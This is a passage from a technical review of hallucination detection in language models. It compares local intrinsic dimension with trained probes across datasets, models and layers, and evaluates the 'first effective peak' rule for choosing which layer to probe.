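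However, accuracy on those question sets rose too, so a falling average dimension isn't a general sign of improvement. *Less is More* also warns against comparing absolute LID values between architectures, so a model with a lower average LID than another isn't necessarily more truthful.

### Trained detectors on new questions and datasets

The usual argument for LID over trained probes is that a formula has fewer ways to overfit than a classifier. Probes can indeed lose accuracy even on new questions from the same dataset. Sharma and colleagues tested HARP, a trained detector, on ten answers to each question. If they divided the answers at random, 75 per cent for training and the rest for testing, about 94 per cent of the questions appeared on both sides:

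$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.94$$

On NQ-Open with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HARP scored 0.810 when the ten answers to a question could be divided between the training and test sets. Its score fell to 0.677 when all ten had to be in the same set, so it had apparently learned to recognise particular questions as well as wrong answers.

Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, using Llama-2-7B. Both datasets involve answering from supplied text, although RAGTruth also includes other tasks. The table gives the overall AUROC of four detectors.

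| Detector | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |

These falls overstate how much of the detectors' ability to identify hallucinations was lost, because recognising the data-to-text task is enough to reach an AUROC of 0.712 on RAGTruth. Logistic regression trained on RAGTruth's question-answering task scored 0.690 on that task and 0.509 on SQuAD, a smaller fall that still left it close to chance. Detectors trained on one of the three RAGTruth tasks and tested on another had AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.65. Yeats and colleagues, citing earlier work on probes, note that more varied training data may help.

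LID lost only 0.011 on average when its neighbours came from another dataset, but this loss can't be compared fairly with the probe results. The probe experiments applied an entire decision rule to new data, while Yin and colleagues replaced only the reference answers and used datasets on which they already knew that LID worked. On newer models, LID is already close to chance on TriviaQA, so its accuracy there can't fall much further.

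Methods that train no classifier can also depend on settings that don't carry over. With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP scored 0.622 on the Dolly dataset when its settings came from Dolly, and 0.501 when they came from RAGTruth. LID's settings include the number of neighbours, the size of the reference set and the layer rule. A fair test, following the advice of Dubanowska and colleagues, would fix all of these on one dataset and report results on another. To test the cut-off as well, it would need to report how many right answers the detector flags and how many wrong ones it misses.

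Another useful test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question, using what Sharma and colleagues call within-question AUROC. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score gets exactly 0.5 on this measure, even if it is very good at identifying hard questions. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5, HARP scored 0.775 in the usual comparison, which pools answers across questions, and 0.678 within questions. Yin and colleagues scored one answer per question in their main experiments, so some of LID's success on Llama-2 could come from recognising hard questions. Recognising them would still help in deciding which answers to check, but not in choosing the best of several answers to the same question.

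### Moving a detector to another model

A reference set or probe built on one model cannot be used directly on another, because each model arranges its hidden states differently. Even if two models use vectors of the same length, the hundredth number in one has no particular relation to the hundredth number in the other, so the distance between a Llama state and a Qwen state is meaningless.

Sharma and colleagues tested their detector, LOTUS, on new models with and without a correction for this problem. LOTUS compresses the hidden states from nine layers into 896 numbers and feeds them to a random forest. Its input is the same size for every model, so a classifier trained on one model can run on another. The correction is a linear map from the new model's numbers to the original model's, fitted on paired responses without truth labels.

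| Trained on → used on | Dataset | Without the map | With the map | Trained on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.637 | 0.874 | 0.892 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3.1-8B | TydiQA | 0.488 | 0.773 | 0.825 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.581 | 0.829 | 0.878 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | TydiQA | 0.444 | 0.818 | 0.878 |

The map recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the two models must represent the difference between right and wrong answers in a similar way. This test changed only the model, so it doesn't show that a detector would still work if the dataset changed too.

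LID needs no such map. A user can run the new model on 2,000 questions and store the hidden states as a new reference set, without labelling any answers. This is an advantage when models change every few months. But the user still has to assume that wrong answers have higher LID in the new model and that the layer rule works there, and checking either assumption requires labels.

Another approach keeps the detector's model fixed. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains probes on the hidden states of a separate "observer" model that reads the finished response. The same probe can then check text from many models, including closed-weight ones. Replacing the observer requires recording hidden states again, which takes under an hour on one A100 GPU, and fitting a new probe. LID could also be measured on an observer's hidden states, but it would then reflect how the observer represents the text, and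 the original model's uncertainty might not be detectable there.

### Longer answers, reasoning, languages and larger models

The main tests of LID use short answers. Wang and colleagues also tested trained probes on summaries of up to 130 tokens, where the best layer rule averaged 0.608 on Llama-3.1 and 0.771 on Mistral, down from 0.725 and 0.853 on whole answers to questions. They didn't report LID on the summaries, so it is unclear whether its scores would fall in the same way.

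When a model writes out a reasoning trace before answering, a single LID estimate at the last token can't show which step was wrong. The model may correct a mistake along the way and finish with the right answer, or reach the right answer through faulty steps. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* estimated dimension during mathematical reasoning, but it used at most 30 tokens per problem and compared layers rather than right and wrong solutions.

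Yin and colleagues expect LID to need little extra work in other languages, but they tested only English. The calculation would be the same, but the cut-off might differ, since Tulchinskii and colleagues found lower token-cloud dimensions in Chinese and Japanese than in English. A multilingual chatbot would also need a reference set for each language or evidence that English neighbours work for the others.

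The original LID experiments used models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the later tests described here used models of similar size or smaller. Leading models are much larger, and most of their developers don't release the weights, so outside researchers can't get the hidden states needed to compute LID. The developers could test LID themselves by storing one hidden state per answer and grading a few thousand answers.

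## Using intrinsic dimension to choose which layer to probe

Intrinsic dimension can also help choose the layer on which to train a probe. The user estimates one dimension for each layer from unlabelled answers, picks a layer from the resulting curve, and trains an ordinary probe there on labelled answers. The probe then scores answers without using the dimension. Wang and colleagues used a similar rule to choose layers for the probes that outperformed LID in the earlier comparison.

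### Dimension and detection across the layers of Llama-2

The idea comes from Yin and colleagues, whose rule was to take the layer after the one where summed LID peaks. They based this rule on curves from Llama-2-7B. On all four datasets, the summed LID rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. LID's AUROC as a detector followed a similar curve one or two layers later.

They suggest that the model first gathers information from the context, which takes more dimensions, and then condenses it to choose a word. The delay, they suggest, occurs because the model needs another layer or two to turn that information into a sign of truth. They test neither idea. Any two curves that rise once and fall once look alike, so the resemblance is weak evidence that dimension and detection are linked. The detection curve also covers only LID, so a trained probe could work best at a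 different layer.

### Two peaks in newer models

Wang and colleagues often saw a second, higher peak near the output of newer models, most commonly on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA. Probes worked best near the first peak, in the middle layers.

A rule that picks the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension therefore fails whenever the late peak is higher. If the peaks are close, such as 20.1 and 20.4, a slightly different sample of answers could also move the choice from the middle of the model to the end.

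Not every model has a second, later peak. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) ran TwoNN on 100-word passages from Wikipedia and found a middle peak in every model, but a late one only in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) saw a late peak in all five of their models, but it was as high as the first only in OLMo. Both groups used ordinary text, while Wang and colleagues used answers to questions, so the height of the late peak may depend on the text as well as the model.

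### The first effective peak

Wang and colleagues call their rule the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension, or FEPoID. It works as follows:

1. Record the last-token hidden state of every answer at every layer.
2. Run TwoNN on each layer's states to get one dimension per layer.
3. Starting from the first layer, look for local maxima, where the dimension is higher than at the layers just before and after.
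4. At each local maximum, look ahead at the next $w$ layers. If the dimension climbs steadily there, reject the peak as a small bump on the way up.
5. Choose the first peak that passes, and train the probe at that layer.

Suppose a model with eleven layers has these dimensions, and $w = 3$:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 8 | 11 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 18 |

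The local maxima are at layers 2, 5 and 10. The values after layer 2 climb steadily (10, 14, 18), so the rule rejects that peak. The values after layer 5 fall (16, 14, 13), so the rule accepts layer 5 and stops. A rule based on the maximum would choose layer 10. With $w = 1$, the original rule would check only layer 3, where the value dips, and would wrongly accept layer 2.

Wang and colleagues set $w$ to 7 for most models and to 3 for Llama-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers. The results were stable over a wide range of $w$, except on TriviaQA with truncated answers, where longer windows did better.

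### Accuracy and cost

The main comparison used a small neural network as the probe, trained at the layer each rule chose. The table gives each rule's average AUROC over five question-answering datasets, using whole answers. The validation-loss rule trains a probe at every layer and picks the layer whose probe has the lowest loss on 1,000 held-out labelled answers.

| Model | First effective peak | Highest dimension | Lowest validation loss |
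|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.725 | 0.684 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.846 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.790 | 0.737 | 0.785 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.754 | 0.724 | 0.754 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.706 | 0.648 | 0.711 |

The first-effective-peak rule scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher than the highest-dimension rule on every model. The two rules scored the same where they evidently chose the same layer, as on SQuAD with Mistral. The gap was large where they chose different layers, as on TriviaQA with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the first effective peak gave 0.814 and the highest dimension 0.618.

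The first effective peak's lead over validation loss is much smaller. On the two instruction-tuned models, it scored higher on six of the ten combinations of model and dataset and tied on three. On the tenth, TriviaQA with Llama, it scored 0.035 lower, which cancelled nearly all of its gains on that model. Validation loss was slightly better on the 1B model, but after first-sentence truncation the first effective peak scored higher, at 0.786 against 0.780.

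Choosing a layer by the first effective peak took about 10 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 30 seconds for validation loss. But those 30 seconds include training all 32 probes, so the user finishes with a working detector. The 20 seconds saved are negligible next to the time needed to generate and label 10,000 answers. The rule needs no labels, but this helps little because the probe needs them anyway. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also tries to avoid a full search, using a measure of how separable each layer's states are and a Bayesian search over layers. However, trying every layer is already quick with probes this small.

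The rule has a clearer advantage on summaries. Averaged over two summarisation datasets, it scored 0.771 on Mistral, compared with 0.734 for the highest dimension and 0.712 for validation loss. On Llama the scores were 0.608, 0.600 and 0.591. Wang and colleagues conclude that validation loss is less reliable for summaries but do not establish why. Noisy losses from weak probes can't be the whole reason, because validation loss trailed the rule by more on Mistral, where the probes worked better.

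### Whether the first peak marks abstract meaning

Wang and colleagues propose that the model encodes abstract meaning at the first effective peak, and that this meaning would be needed to judge truth. To test this, they trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the chosen layer and at the three layers on either side. In five tests, the probes predicted whether an answer was correct. The other three tests used unrelated text. In these, the probes predicted whether a word in a sentence had been replaced with a random one (Odd Man Out), the topic of an article (AG's News), and the type of thing an encyclopedia entry describes (DBPedia). The table shows part of the results.

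| Layer relative to the chosen one | SQuAD | PsiLoQA | Odd Man Out | AG's News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.983 | 0.832 |
| −1 | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.822 | 0.984 | 0.840 |
| 0 | 0.858 | 0.885 | 0.825 | 0.984 | 0.839 |
| +1 | 0.831 | 0.792 | 0.823 | 0.983 | 0.818 |
| +3 | 0.857 | 0.873 | 0.817 | 0.983 | 0.775 |

The chosen layer was best on four of the eight tests, tied for best on another and close to best on the rest. This supports using it for a probe, but gives little evidence of how much meaning it encodes. On Odd Man Out and AG's News, all seven layers scored within 0.01 of one another, so the relevant information was available at all of them. On PsiLoQA, the score dropped by 0.093 one layer after the peak and had mostly recovered two layers later. That looks more like instability in the probes than a change in what the layers encode. The tests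 also leave out the late peak, so they can't show whether the first peak encodes more meaning than the late one.

Cheng and colleagues ran a broader test, probing every layer of five models. They found that information about the surface of a sentence, such as its length, declined as the dimension rose to its first peak. Accuracy on tests of grammar and meaning was at or near its maximum during the peak. The lower dimension of shuffled text, mentioned earlier, also suggests that the peak depends on the model processing meaningful language. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 across layers between a layer's dimension and how well it predicted people's brain responses to language.

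These results help explain why a probe does badly before the first peak, but not why it does badly near the output. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, accuracy on grammar and meaning mostly stayed high after the peak. But information about specific words increased again in later layers, probably because the model was preparing to choose its next token. This might make errors harder for a probe to detect, but nobody has shown that it does.

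In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) instead conclude that meaning is clearest at the layer where the dimension reaches a minimum after the first peak, and they recommend using it. In the invented example, this would be layer 8. Their main evidence comes from models of proteins and images. In a preliminary test on Llama-2-70B, sentences with the same sentiment were also most often neighbours at the first such minimum.

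The disagreement may come from how the two groups measured meaning. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the states of all tokens and checked whether an item's nearest neighbours had the same label. Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on last-token states. A classifier can work if some direction separates the classes, even when members of the same class don't lie close together as the neighbour test requires. Hallucination probes resemble the classifiers, so the peak is a reasonable choice for them. LID depends on neighbours, which might be why it worked best just after the peak on Llama-2. Wang and colleagues did not include the minimum-dimension rule in their comparison.

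### How much the exact layer matters

The comparison also doesn't include a fixed middle layer. The first effective peak is usually near the middle, so it is unclear how much estimating the dimension improves on always using layer 16 of 32.

A probe on a fixed middle layer can score almost as well as one on the best layer. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared layers in three models on three datasets of supplied right and wrong answers. The best single layer averaged 0.952 and a fixed middle layer 0.941. Lee, Seo and Lim also used cross-validation on the training data to find the five best layers, trained a probe on each and averaged the predictions. This scored 0.954 and took about 35 seconds. Supplied answers are easier to classify than a model's own, so choosing a poor layer could lower the score more when the probe is used on a model's own answers.

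An image experiment shows that the first-effective-peak rule can choose a layer outside the middle of the network. In a vision model classifying small photographs, accuracy rose all the way to the final layer. The dimension peaked at the second-to-last layer, so the rule chose that one. A rule that picks the layer with the highest dimension would have chosen it too, so this test doesn't show an advantage for using the first peak.

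Language models whose best layer is far from the middle would provide a harder test of the rule. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained probes on three Qwen3 models. The median best layer after the model had answered was 15 layers from the end on TriviaQA, 9 on school mathematics and 3 on medical exam questions. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found best layers at 9 per cent of the depth of GPT-2 Small and 85 per cent of the depth of Qwen2.5-7B, although it used activations from position 0 rather than the last token. Neither paper measured intrinsic dimension. The first effective peak would have to move almost to the output for the rule to find the best layer on the medical questions.

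### A layer's dimension and an answer's LID

The success of these probes does not show that false answers have higher LID. The rule assigns one dimension to a whole layer, so swapping all the truth labels would not change which layer it chooses. The probe can then separate true from false answers even if their local dimensions are the same.

In the same experiments, probes on the layers chosen by intrinsic dimension worked well even on datasets where LID itself detected hallucinations at close to chance. First-sentence truncation also made the probes on Llama much more accurate without changing the dimension of the chosen layers much, so the height of the peak does not measure how much information about truth a layer contains.

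LID's weakness in those tests came partly from how the layer was chosen, so the first-effective-peak rule might improve it. A user could compute each answer's LID at the layer this rule selects, or one or two layers later, without any labels. Wang and colleagues tested LID only with the original layer rule, so the size of any improvement is unknown.
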